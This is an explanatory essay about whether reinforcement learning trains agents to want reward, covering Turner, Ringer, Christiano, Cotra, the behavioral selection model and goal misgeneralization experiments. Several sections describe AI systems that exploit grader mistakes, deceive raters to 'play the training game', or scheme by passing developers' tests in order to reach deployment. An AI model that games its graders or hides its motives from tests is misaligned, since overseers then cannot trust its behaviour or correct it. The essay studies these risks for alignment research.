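In the essay's first version, Turner called reward an "antecedent-computation-reinforcer", meaning that it strengthens whichever computations in the network led to it. On 15 November 2022 he added a note saying that this is not true in general of policy gradient methods. He wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, and in that way "chisels cognitive grooves" into the agent.

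The equation shows what was wrong with the first version. Suppose the robot's network has a detector for crumpled paper, but the weight connecting the detector to the gripping score is zero. The robot sees some crumpled paper and grips it by luck. The detector is active, with a value of 1, but has no influence on the choice. Raising its weight would have made gripping more probable, so the gradient for that weight is 0.5. After a reward of 1, the update raises the weight from zero to 0.5, which creates a connection between the detector and the gripping score.

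This matters because the essay claimed in its first version that agents which do not think about reward before getting it will not become reward optimizers, since there will be no reward-oriented computations to reinforce. A different detector in the example could be one that is active when the person's hand moves toward the button. If it is active while the robot grips, the update connects it to gripping in the same way, even though it did not contribute to the choice.

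Turner replaced the sentence. In the new text, he accepts that training could connect a prediction of reward to an action, but says this is only one way an agent's values could develop. He adds that the shortest path to becoming a reward optimizer seems to start from an agent that already makes some decisions for the sake of reward.

The new connection is also far from being a goal. It makes the robot grip more readily when a hand approaches the button, so the hand works as a cue. A reward optimizer would seek out button presses even when there was no trash. The update also connects gripping to any other detector that was active at the time. In a room with blue walls, that includes the detector for blue, but nobody expects the robot to start pursuing blue walls.

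Even so, the correction weakened the essay more than the short note suggests. The passage about the button still argues that the robot's thoughts about reward have not been reinforced in the past "and so" its present decision will not aim at reward. That inference fit the first version, but after the correction it needs a further premise about which connections training tends to build.

Turner offered such a premise in a footnote, guessing that networks change most easily along the lines of concepts they already have. For example, an animal that already runs from wolves can easily learn to run from all large furry animals after a bear frightens it. Similarly, a robot that has concepts of cups and bins but not of reward would more easily learn goals about cups and bins. A language model has the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so the same premise implies that it can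 learn reward-seeking more easily, as Turner has since acknowledged.

### Dogs that never get a biscuit

Many readers first understood the mechanism from Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, a restatement published at the end of 2022. A model trained in the ordinary way never gets anything like a dog's biscuit, though Ringer had once pictured reinforcement learning as training a dog that likes biscuits and learns that sitting when told gets it more of them. Ringer asks the reader to imagine that the model is conscious. It wakes with no memories, does some things and blacks out. Then it wakes again with no memories, and with its mind altered so that some actions come slightly more readily. Ringer recommends thinking of reinforcement learning as selection rather than incentive, as if somebody asked a hundred dogs to sit, bred the ones that did and killed the others, until eventually there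 was a dog that sat on command.

Deception by AI is still as much of a worry under the restatement. Suppose people rate a chatbot's answers and sometimes approve of an answer that they would reject if they knew more. Training makes such answers more common, even if the chatbot does not want approval. Training may also produce a chatbot with an internal goal that closely tracks the ratings, which gives it a reason to deceive the raters. Ringer had previously conflated these two possibilities.

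Commenters on *Models Don't "Get Reward"* offered several corrections. Breeding is a poor match for gradient descent because a breeder doesn't need to know how a dog's brain produces sitting, whereas the gradient measures how each weight affects the action. One reader suggested comparing training to a surgeon who studies a single dog's brain, alters it to make sitting more likely, and wipes the dog's memory each time. Another defended the comparison to rewarding a dog with a biscuit. The biscuit goes to the dog's stomach, while a chemical signal adjusts connections in its brain at that moment, much as a training program adjusts weights. However, dogs also remember earlier biscuits and expect more, and Ringer's model cannot remember earlier episodes.

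Other readers pointed out that parts of many systems do use reward. For example, the value function that supplies a baseline learns directly from rewards. Ringer replied that the policy still observes only the environment. But engineers often use one network for both the policy and the value function, so the layers that choose actions also learn to predict reward. Such a network may well represent something close to expected reward, though that doesn't mean it pursues reward. Decision Transformers, another kind of system, take a reward figure as an input. Ringer agreed that these "get" reward, but considered them closer to text generators than to agents that want it.

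Ringer's boldest claim was that a learned goal will obviously be something other than getting more reward, since the model never sees the reward. A reader asked whether this was necessarily true or only probable, since some models might already optimize a sufficiently simple reward function. Ringer proposed a test case in which the reward is the number of e's in the output. Training might produce a model that tries to write as many e's as it can, which Ringer called an "e" maximizer. The reader saw no difference between that and a reward maximizer. Ringer suggested that it depends on whether "reward function" means a ranking of possible outputs or a particular piece of code, but the reader saw no sense in tying the function to one piece of code and kept the objection. Turner's pizza test can distinguish the two maximizers. If a bug in the code gives a blank page a score of a million, an "e"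 maximizer that knows about the bug will keep writing e's, while a reward maximizer will hand in the blank page.

Ringer's reason does not support the conclusion, because an agent can want something without ever observing it. People work for posthumous fame, and a language model trained on text about graders could aim for a high score that it will never see. A policy need not observe reward during training. This removes one simple route to wanting reward, in which the agent notices a pleasant signal and learns to seek it, but leaves other routes open.

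Ringer also used the selection view to explain an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. This looks odd if reward is an incentive, because the agent had seemed to want the coin, but the selection view makes it unsurprising, because going to the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward in training. One commenter replied that incentives explain the result equally well, since a dog that gets biscuits for answering calculus questions, when the answer always happens to be six, will learn to put its paw on the six. In both cases, the training did not determine which behavior the learner would pick up.

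### Is a reward function a statement of what people want?

Turner's claim about utility is harder to judge. A utility function ranks outcomes, and only the ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps matter, so adding 10 to every value changes none of an agent's choices. Rewards in simple REINFORCE work differently, because each one multiplies an update to the network.

In the earlier example, suppose gripping earns 1, passing earns 0, and the robot happens to pass first. The reward is 0 and nothing changes. Now add 10 to both rewards, so that gripping earns 11 and passing earns 10. As utilities, the new numbers represent the same preference for gripping. But if the robot passes first, the update multiplies the gradient by 10, and the probability of passing jumps from 0.50 to 0.99995. The robot will then try gripping only about once in 22,000 attempts, so it has nearly settled on the worse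 action before trying the better one. A suitable baseline prevents this, and in practice engineers would use one along with a much smaller learning rate. Both measures correct the training process, since the rewards already ranked the two actions correctly.

Turner therefore recommends thinking of rewards as a reinforcement schedule, meaning a plan for which behaviour to strengthen, when, and by how much.

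One objection is that people write reward functions to say what they want. Sutton and Barto advise designers to use reward to tell the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper about training that produces networks with goals of their own, made the same point in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He wrote that reward functions "often are structured as objectives", and that anyone with access to AIXI could plug one in and get an agent that maximizes it.

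Turner answers with reward shaping, which means giving extra rewards for steps toward the real aim, as in his example of a dog learning to stand. Engineers do this constantly, because a robot that earns nothing until the floor is clean may never earn its first reward. In *How can reward be unnecessary as a ground-truth signal about alignment?*, Turner accepts that reward can be used to mark what is good, and that this often works, but he denies that marking what is good is part of how reward functions mechanically.

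The distinction predates the essay. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) credits earlier work with observing that reward can define the task and can also lay a trail of "bread crumbs" that helps an agent learn it. Shaping is the second use, so it shows that a reward function need not express what its designers want. Some reward functions still do so fairly directly, if imperfectly, such as one that gives a coding model 1 for passing a set of tests and 0 for failing.

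Marklund and colleagues treat mixing means and ends in a reward function as a distortion. They are clearly right about an agent that maximizes its reward function, because it will pursue the means at the expense of the end. On Turner's account, the mixture is harmless if the trained network learns to pursue the end, which depends on details of training that the reward function alone does not determine.

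Chris van Merwijk, another co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, wondered whether the disagreement was only about vocabulary. He compared two positions that both hold that the reward function affects behaviour only by reinforcing things in the network. One calls the function an "objective" and the other refuses to use that word. He could not find any prediction on which they differed. Turner replied that the word had led many people to reason badly, and that he kept having to correct them. Van Merwijk seems to be right about the mechanism.

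The choice of words affects which questions researchers ask. In a November 2022 dialogue with Pope and Grietzer about how far Turner's view could go, Leon Lang played devil's advocate and suggested that a fairly dumb reward might be enough if the environment let the agent reach it only by behaving in the right way. Someone who thinks of reward as a statement of values would be unlikely to consider that plan. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner draws on the same idea, that the function's purpose is to shape the network, when he objects to capturing human wishes in a loss function.

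Ngo thought this went too far. Developers have few tools for shaping what a network learns, and he considered a better reward function the most powerful of them. For example, an agent that earns reward for lying will probably become less honest. Turner accepted this as common sense, but he doubted that anyone knew how more elaborate improvements to a reward function would affect a network's values. The claim about utility is plausible because the update equation uses reward only as a multiplier, not as a description of a goal. But what developers reward still strongly influences what they get, so they have good reason to keep asking whether the reward matches what they want.

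### What the update leaves open

Turner's prediction that trained systems will not mainly pursue reward does not follow from the equation alone. A robot that wants a clean floor, one that wants reward and one that runs on habit can all grip the same cups in training. The update makes gripping more probable in each, because the equation contains no term for the reason behind an action. Which of the three a training run is likely to produce depends on the network's initial weights, what it can already represent and the situations it encounters.

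Turner wrote that he did not know of any tight mechanistic story in which a very capable AI comes to optimize mainly for reward, and that he would love to hear one. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, offered one in the comments. In his story, engineers feed the reward to the network as an input. A curious agent will notice that this number changes with its behaviour, and eventually it may consider raising it on purpose. Even if it decides against this, a slightly different network would have tried it and earned more reward, so training should push the weights toward that network.

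Quintin Pope replied that REINFORCE strengthens only actions the agent has taken. If the agent never acts on the idea, the update equation has no reward from doing so to multiply by. The reply is correct about the equation, but it makes Turner's prediction depend on what agents happen to try, and even one success could be enough to start the reinforcement.

Olli Järviniemi ranked the essay among the best of its year in a LessWrong review. He later added that he regretted not saying more explicitly that reward-seeking behaviour is "totally compatible with the point of the post", and that he considered various forms of it very likely. Steven Byrnes broadly agreed with Turner about the mechanism, but would have written that agents will not necessarily try to maximize reward, rather than that they will not. The update equation supports only Byrnes's weaker claim.

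## Does selecting for reward produce agents that want reward?

Someone can expect trained agents to want reward without appealing to the definition of reinforcement learning. The usual route is an argument from selection:

1. Training changes a network in whatever direction earns more reward.
2. A capable policy that wants reward, and understands how the grader assigns it, will earn at least as much as any other policy.
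3. So a long training run will probably end with a policy that wants reward.

The words "at least as much" allow for ties. If a robot that wants button presses and a robot that wants a clean floor earn the same reward, the pressure toward higher reward favours neither, and some other factor must determine which one training produces. Much of the dispute is about how often such ties occur in real training.

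Turner accepted in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training implicitly selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but denied that this implies they want reward. He wrote that the argument would be too weak to show that reinforcement learning produces reward optimizers, even if that were true.

### The comparison with evolution

Turner used the same counterexample Yudkowsky had used a month earlier. Natural selection favored passing on genes, but it produced people who mostly do not have that goal. This shows that selecting for something does not always produce agents that want it, but one example is little evidence of how often it fails to.

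Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, was not persuaded. He replied in the comments that people seem to have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen it. He agreed that human minds fall short of evolution's optimum in many ways, but he could not see how this pointed to any particular way that training a network would fall short.

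Turner also argued that people do not single-mindedly pursue the reward signal in their own brains. Christiano found this even less convincing than Turner's other argument from human beings. He objected that a lot goes on in a brain besides reinforcement learning, and that the rest has a massive effect on what people want. Steven Byrnes answered that the code for an artificial reinforcement learner also contains a lot besides the reward calculation, and people still readily call the result a reinforcement learning agent.

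Ngo has suggested that evolution did not make people care about their genes because caring about one's children, who are visible, is an easier goal to learn. He expected reward to be a hard goal to learn for the same reason, since a policy usually does not observe it during an episode. Another commenter thought the comparison unfair, because people had no concept of a gene while they were evolving, whereas a capable model will understand reward while it is still being trained. This commenter suggested comparing the wish for children with the wish to leave a legacy after death, since people have both wishes even though they never see their own legacy.

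### Coins, corners and keys

Turner's other answer, which does not depend on biology, is that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies it in training, so agents that want reward have no advantage over agents that want the task done. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a certain place, and that place contains the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching the place and for approaching red things.

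Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown how such a tie can turn out, with the CoinRun agent that kept running to the right after they moved the coin. They trained it with PPO on program-generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorizing a few of them. The only reward was 10 for getting the coin, which lay beside the end wall in training. When the researchers put the coin in random reachable places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

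An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so a fair test needs a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reported a later experiment in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could easily explain the difference.

To find out what the network was pursuing instead, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and went through it every time, which fits "move right" better than "go to the wall". But its value function gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. The policy and value function therefore tracked different things, even though they came from the same training run, and neither tracked the coin.

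In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, and occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

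These networks started from random weights and had no evident concept of a reward signal, so the experiments did not compare wanting reward with wanting something else. The results support Turner's point that the reward function alone does not settle ties. Langosco and colleagues expected ease of learning to settle many of them, favoring goals that are simpler or that the agent can make progress on more often. They also cite earlier work that complicates the selection argument, since an agent with limited experience or computing power can often earn more of the true reward by pursuing a substitute, as an animal may leave more descendants by wanting food than by wanting descendants.

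The same experiments show that a small change in training can break a tie. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and its agent could find coins anywhere. The result was less clear in a maze game where the agent's target was a piece of cheese, placed first always in the top right corner and then somewhere in a region around it. Heading for the corner now meant losing some reward, but the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

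### Christiano's reply

Christiano's main objection was that, in training on real tasks, a policy of choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task, if the system has a sophisticated understanding of the world. He therefore usually expected gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of the weights, to select the reward-directed policy over time. The two policies would perform equally well only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice. Christiano called this "an extremely strong condition" and said he would have expected the essay to mention it if the essay relied on it.

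He also rejected the idea that the agent would first have to stumble on an unusual trick, such as seizing the button. If graders make ordinary mistakes, training episodes already include cases where pleasing the grader differs from doing the task. Turner disagreed about how much depends on what an agent happens to try.

Turner had asked for a mechanistic story of how an AI comes to optimize mainly for reward. Christiano replied that there was an obvious one: if model A gets a lower loss than model B, we have a strong reason to expect gradient descent to find A. He conceded that this was not a theorem, and that a mix of heuristics might be faster or simpler than explicit thought about reward. But he thought Turner should explain specifically how gradient descent would fail here.

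Christiano compared the case with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If gradient descent cannot make a network think about reward unless it already does, he argued, it should be equally surprising that GPT-3 came to think about what words mean instead of relying only on statistical associations between them. GPT-3 did not think about meanings early in training either, but it learned to because doing so helps predict text.

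Turner replied that Christiano's appeal to lower loss was a reason to expect the result, "possibly a good one", but not a mechanistic explanation, by which he meant an account of the causal chain that produces it. He also thought the comparison with GPT-3 was imperfect. In next-word prediction, the text supplies the right answer at every step and the gradient points toward it, whereas in reinforcement learning the gradient can use only the scores of outputs the network has produced.

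Turner then sketched his own account, using an agent that earns reward for getting out of mazes. The agent has to go right when the exit is on the right, but not when a wall is in the way. Because its decision depends on exits and walls, training builds features that tell them apart. Nothing similar forces the agent to represent the number in the computer's reward register. This argument is convincing for a maze, but it works against him when a person grades a language model's answers. The model's choice between two answers can depend on what the grader will accept, so by the same reasoning training should build features that represent the grader.

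### A grader that is wrong 2 per cent of the time

Suppose a program grades a coding model by running tests, and in 2 of every 100 tasks the tests wrongly pass only incorrect code. One policy, the task-follower, always writes correct code and earns an average reward of 0.98. Another, the grader-follower, works out what the tests will accept, writes that, and earns 1.00. If somebody fixes the tests, both earn 1.00.

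To see how much pressure a gap of 0.02 creates, suppose the network acts as a grader-follower with probability $p$ and as a task-follower otherwise, and that a single adjustable score $z$ sets this probability, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The REINFORCE equation then gives an average change per episode of

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] = \alpha\, p\,(1-p)\,(1.00 - 0.98)$$

With a learning rate of 1, and ignoring chance variation, a network that starts at $p$ = 1 per cent needs about 5,400 episodes to reach 50 per cent. If the tests were wrong in 20 per cent of tasks, it would need about 540. If the tests were never wrong, the average change would be zero, however long training went on. The starting point matters as much as the gap. A network that starts at 0.1 per cent needs about 51,000 episodes, because it rarely follows the grader at first and so rarely gets credit for doing so.

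The example depends on the model being able to predict the mistakes. If the tests erred at random, the grader-follower couldn't exploit them, and both policies would earn the same. The example also leaves out a third policy. Suppose all the faulty tests involve one old library. A policy that habitually writes the expected wrong code for that library, and correct code everywhere else, earns 1.00 without reasoning about the grader. Christiano's argument shows that a pure task-follower is at a disadvantage, but not that a policy which reasons about reward will beat one whose habits fit the grader's mistakes.

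Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, argued that an agent could plausibly end up wanting the task if reward matched the task almost perfectly except when the agent seized control of the reward. He thought this less plausible if there are small mismatches everywhere, as when people rate a model's answers and it can nearly always do slightly better by predicting which answer they will rate highest. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but replied that they might not be equal. Training often includes regularization, extra terms that favour some networks over others regardless of reward, and these could outweigh a small, steady advantage. In the example, a penalty of more than 0.02 per episode on the grader-follower would be enough.

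### Cotra's well-informed student

In the same month as Turner's essay, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked through the selection argument for an imagined system in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. In her scenario, a company called Magma trains a model named Alex, first to predict what comes next in many kinds of data, and then by reinforcement from human ratings and other measures of performance on a wide range of difficult tasks. Cotra assumed that this recipe works well enough to automate scientific research, that Magma pushes ahead as fast as it can, and that it takes only basic safety measures. She did not think all of this was likely. She made the last two assumptions to show what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent it.

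The main step concerns what Alex knows. Cotra used "situational awareness" to mean an agent's understanding of itself, its position and the forces that shape it, and treated it as a matter of degree. A video game character has none, a dog knows that it is less likely to be scolded for stealing food when nobody is looking, and a literature student may know exactly how a professor's politics affect grades. Cotra expected Alex to be at least as well informed as the student, because its work would include designing and training models like itself and Magma would want it to know that it was an assistant in training.

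Such a model would find that honesty often lowers its reward. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have received more reward for not saying that the Earth goes round the Sun. Modern graders presumably have blind spots too. Alex could also improve things graders notice, such as a supply chain's daily efficiency, at the expense of things they rarely check, such as its resistance to rare shortages. Cotra concluded that training would push Alex to "play the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to the researchers while knowingly disregarding what they want whenever doing so increases its reward.

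Magma would try to train such behaviour away by setting up situations that tempt Alex to deceive, penalizing any deception it found, and testing Alex again on new cases. Cotra expected this to work for any misbehaviour that people could recognize and test for, so that Alex would eventually pass every test Magma could devise. Deception would still earn more reward in cases where graders did not notice it.

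Cotra's conclusion is broader than the claim Turner denied, because a model can play the training game without wanting reward for its own sake. Alex might earn reward as a means to some other aim. Cotra does assume that training will find the higher-scoring policy. Ngo agreed that reinforcing agents for high reward is a good reason to take the reward-optimizer hypothesis seriously, but he thought her claim was too strong if the effect might appear only in systems well above human level. A commenter who defended her put the chance at about even.

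In *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra described evidence that would change her mind. Researchers would take a model that demonstrably recognizes red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it would learn to approach purple ones. She wanted many such results across different domains. The original CoinRun result does not qualify, because running right earned as much reward as going for the coin. The maze agent that kept to the corner even though this earned it less reward is closer to what she described, but it had no prior training that could have taught it to recognize cheese.

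### The behavioral selection model

In reinforcement learning, the agent does the task, the grader judges that it did, the program records a reward, and the update strengthens whatever produced the actions. In December 2025, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* drew such steps as a causal diagram and used it to compare many possible motives.

The model's basic unit is the cognitive pattern, which is any computation inside an AI that affects what it does. A pattern's influence is how much the AI's choices would change without it. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result X. The term describes only behaviour, not separate parts inside the network. In the main example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a second AI model. Patterns that lead to reward in training gain influence in deployment,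 which can bring about further results, such as long-term power. To judge how strongly training favours a motivation, one finds X on the model's diagram and asks whether pursuing X would also increase the pattern's influence.

Three kinds of motivation are the best possible in this diagram. Fitness-seekers, which include agents that want reward, want influence in deployment or one of its close causes. Schemers want something that influence would help them get, such as power for some distant purpose, so they earn reward as a means. Kludges are bundles of narrower motives that together earn the maximum reward, like those of the coder with a special habit for one old library.

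The motives developers intend usually earn less reward than these, since an agent that cares only about correct code loses reward wherever the tests are wrong. This part of the model is consistent with Christiano's view. But the model also supports Turner's complaint that selection does not specifically favor agents that want reward, since schemers and kludges can score just as well.

To choose among them, the model adds priors, meaning everything other than selection that makes a motive more or less likely. A general motive such as wanting reward may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of special ones. It also helps when training keeps introducing new tasks, because an agent that wants reward can work out what to do, while a kludge has no habit for the new task. But habits are quicker to use because they skip the reasoning, and a few may be enough if developers reuse the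 same few grading methods. Pretraining also pulls the network toward human-like behaviour, and many current AI models probably finish training without some forms of cheating that would have earned reward, because they never tried them.

Before releasing a model, developers can test it for simple reward-seeking, for example by credibly offering it a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that cares only about reward will accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train this tendency out. A schemer has reason to refuse, because it needs to reach deployment. So testing works against simple reward-seeking, but developers who cannot recognize schemers may end up selecting for them.

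The model explains little if the order of events matters a great deal. An AI that gets caught early in a clumsy trick may never try the subtler version that would have earned reward, and the diagram does not represent such histories. A follow-up in May 2026, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, added that the original had neglected reflection, in which an AI thinks over its own motives, and which might turn out to be the main cause of what AIs want. It also pointed out that culture accounts for much of human motivation, and suggested that culture could similarly shape the motives of AI systems once they share memories and stay coherent over long periods.

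### *Physics of RL*

The behavioral selection model compares motives without calculating how quickly any of them spreads. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, does so for one case, which is whether training will make a model reason habitually about getting reward and act on it. The post sorts every training episode into those with such reasoning and those without. For a single type of task, which it calls an environment, the average reward is

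$$J = p\, s_{\text{reward}} + (1-p)\, s_{\text{local}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model reasons about reward, $s_{\text{reward}}$ is its average reward when it does, and $s_{\text{local}}$ is its average reward when it relies on habits suited to that environment. The coding example has this form, with the two skills fixed at 1.00 and 0.98. In *Physics of RL*, each skill has a "learnability" that sets its basic rate of improvement, and it improves faster the more often the model uses it. Both skills can eventually reach a perfect score, so a tie is always possible.

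When there is only one environment and reward-seeking starts out rare, it can take over in two ways. It may start with an advantage in skill that local habits improve too slowly to overcome, or it may start with no advantage but improve fast enough to pull ahead. If local habits reach a perfect score first, the advantage disappears and training stops favoring reward-seeking.

Adding environments changes the result because learning in one can carry over to others. Working out what a grader wants might help with essays, proofs and code, whereas a trick for one old library helps with little else. In the simplest version, where all environments are alike, adding more of them has the same effect as speeding up learning in one, and learning speeds up most for skills that transfer well. The post concludes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. It defines the critical diversity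 as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. This number is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relation is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations with up to 10,000 dissimilar environments gave similar lines. Only the slopes of these lines are very informative, because the author adjusted the scale of each simulation to bring the critical diversity into a convenient range.

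Turner had raised this possibility in 2022 in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He wrote that training on varied tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might reinforce thoughts about reward on every task but each specialized habit on only one. He added that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

*Physics of RL* warns against taking its details seriously. Its equations assume that ordinary improvement at a task does not improve the reward-seeking version of the skill. This is probably false, since a model that knows what the tests check still has to write the code. The equations also add up transfer from different environments in the simplest possible way, and treat reward-seeking as a single quantity that an episode either shows or lacks. One commenter wanted the equations to include a penalty for building skills, and noted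 that generality alone does not distinguish reward-seeking, because arithmetic generalizes well too. Another asked whether the post distinguishes an AI that seizes its reward signal from one that forces its user to exercise because reward depends on heart rate and step count. The author replied that it was not meant to. The post is only about whether a model thinks about how it is graded, and a model that does so might behave perfectly well.

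Geodesic, a group that studies models just before reinforcement learning, later took up the same question and put more weight on the starting point. Its *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the strategies a model happens to explore first can determine which one it ends up with. The coding example is similar, since a habit that was ten times rarer took more than nine times as long to spread.

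The prediction about varied training rests mainly on the assumption that skill at reasoning about reward transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skill does. The author thought existing training runs were too complicated to show whether this is true, and proposed testing it in small language models. The test would make reward-seeking advantageous on some tasks, train the models on one task at a time, and measure how much of each kind of skill transfers to the other tasks.

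## Can an agent avoid learning to want reward?

Training can strengthen only what a network does, so a coding model that never follows its grader cannot earn reward for doing so, however large the advantage would have been. Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that capable agents may well never learn to want reward, because the world is too big for any agent to try everything, and an agent that understands its own training has a reason to avoid experiences that would teach it to want reward.

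### What the convergence theorems guarantee

According to some theorems, a reinforcement learner must end up with a policy that maximizes reward. Turner replied that if these theorems applied to people, a learning algorithm could force someone to become a drug addict.

His example uses value iteration, a method that keeps a table with an estimated value for each state the agent could be in. The program goes through the table repeatedly and replaces each entry using the rule

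$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, V(s') \,\right]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the state the action leads to. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each pass multiplies the largest error in the table by at most $\gamma$, so the entries converge to the correct values whatever their starting values. An agent that then always takes the best action according to the table does as well as any policy can.

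Turner gave no figures, but suppose that staying at home brings a reward of 1 at every step, forever. The drugs are ten steps away, and the journey there brings no reward. The drugs bring a reward of 100 once, and no reward follows. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, going to the drugs is worth 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35, to someone at home. Staying at home is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the optimal policy is to go to the drugs.

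If every entry starts at zero, the first pass gives the drugs a value of 100. The second gives the last stop before them a value of 90, and the third gives the stop before that 81. For ten passes the entry for home reflects only the rewards of staying there, and climbs to 6.5. On the eleventh it jumps to 35. If the drugs had been 22 steps away, their value from home would have been slightly less than 10, and the optimal policy would have been to stay there. But a large enough reward would make the trip optimal from any fixed distance.

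The program in this example could work out the value of the trip without anyone taking it, because a programmer had supplied a complete list of states, with the reward and result of every action. Q-learning, a related method, needs no such list and learns from the agent's own steps, but its convergence theorem requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state forever.

A Q-learning agent that starts with all its estimates at zero and stays at home will eventually learn the correct value of staying, which is 10. Its estimate for the drugs will still be zero, because the program changes an estimate only after the agent has taken that action and seen the result. Occasional random moves do not help much. If the agent acts at random a tenth of the time, choosing evenly between going on and turning back, it has a 5 per cent chance of going on at each step and will complete all ten steps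 about once in ten trillion attempts. The theorem still holds, because it assumes an endless series of attempts.

Turner pointed out that a real agent that tried every action would soon kill itself. Byrnes gave the example of an agent dropping an anvil on its own head. No sensible designer would build an agent that explores like this, and Turner concluded that the theorems don't apply to real agents "even in spirit". He later added that the limit is poorly defined. For instance, it matters whether the data or the training time goes to infinity first. The proofs also assume that the agent cannot modify the training program to set its own learning rate to zero.

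"Even in spirit" is too strong. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Oliver Sourbut accepted Pope's point about untried actions, except where learning from similar actions affects them as a side effect. That exception matters for a neural network, which has no separate table entry for each state and may correctly treat a large dose as similar to a small one. Sourbut also said that getting agents to explore enough is about half the point of these algorithms. Another commenter observed that some people do travel abroad for drugs. The theorems don't guarantee that a trained agent will want reward, but engineers constantly try to bring their systems closer to the conditions under which the theorems would guarantee it.

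### Raspberries and blueberries

In the drug example, the agent misses the reward because it never finds it. Turner also expected capable agents to pass up some rewards deliberately. If the trash robot wants a clean floor and knows how it would change after pressing its own button, it can foresee that it would spend its days pressing buttons and leave the floor dirty. That is bad by its present standards, so it leaves the button alone. This reasoning, called goal preservation, works for almost any goal, so Turner expected it to be common. In a footnote, he quotes Pope as saying that the robot would probably still want control of the button, to stop anyone from using it to change the robot's values.

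Goal preservation protects an agent only if it already has other values and can predict how an experience would change them. A clumsy young robot might bump into the reward button by accident. Turner advised keeping the button away from an AI until it can model the consequences of pressing it, and compared this to keeping cocaine out of a crib. Byrnes likewise imagined raising young AI systems where they could not reach their own reward, and letting them out once they had enough foresight to avoid it.

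Turner gave a more detailed version of the argument in a reply to Christiano. An agent has learned to seek raspberries, each of which brought a reward of 1. It now faces a maze that contains a blueberry worth 100. If the agent eats the blueberry, training will make it seek blueberries, and it will then collect fewer raspberries. An agent that understands this can cut its probability of exploring the maze to zero. Training then has no blueberry episodes to learn from, so the expected update toward blueberries is also zero.

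The REINFORCE equation shows how close to zero the probability has to be. Suppose the agent enters the maze and eats the blueberry with a probability of one in a million per episode, a single adjustable score sets this probability, and the learning rate is 0.1. Over 100,000 episodes, the agent has about a 90 per cent chance of never going in, in which case the blueberry doesn't affect it. But a single visit raises the probability to about 2 per cent, and a second raises it to over 99 per cent. Methods such as PPO limit how far one update can move a policy, so a real agent could probably visit a few more times before this happened, but it would still have to avoid the blueberry very consistently.

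The agent must also control its own exploration. Turner accepted that an agent forced to wirehead would become a wireheader. Engineers can take some of that control away during training by adding random actions, starting episodes halfway through the maze, or training the network on recordings of another agent eating blueberries.

Curiosity could have a similar effect without any help from engineers. Turner approved one story in the comments as a fair illustration of his view. In it, an agent that earns reward for human approval first learns to be honest and helpful. Later it realises that tricking people would also earn approval, but it avoids this because it does not want to become an agent that tricks people. Daniel Filan doubted this. He expected training in a complicated environment to reinforce a habit of trying new things in case they turn out well, which would push the agent toward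 manipulation. Turner replied that experience would refine the habit into trying new things that do not obviously threaten one's current values. He thought this might be why he was curious about mathematics and art but not about a life of crime, though he was not very confident that the story would carry over to AI.

### Would a planner take the blueberry anyway?

Jacob Cannell thought Turner's imagined agent had a bizarre combination of abilities. He argued that to avoid the maze, the agent has to predict how a reward of 100 would change it, so it must also be able to predict the reward itself. Any sensible agent that plans with a model would then get the blueberry, unless something else weighed against it. Cannell offered to bet that EfficientZero would do so. EfficientZero is a 2021 program that learned to play Atari games from about two hours of experience per game, by planning with a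 model it had learned.

Another commenter answered that an agent can predict reward without choosing its actions by it. The agent may use its model to forecast what will happen and then evaluate the forecast by its learned values, which need not match the reward. A chess program, for instance, has to evaluate positions long before its search can reach a checkmate.

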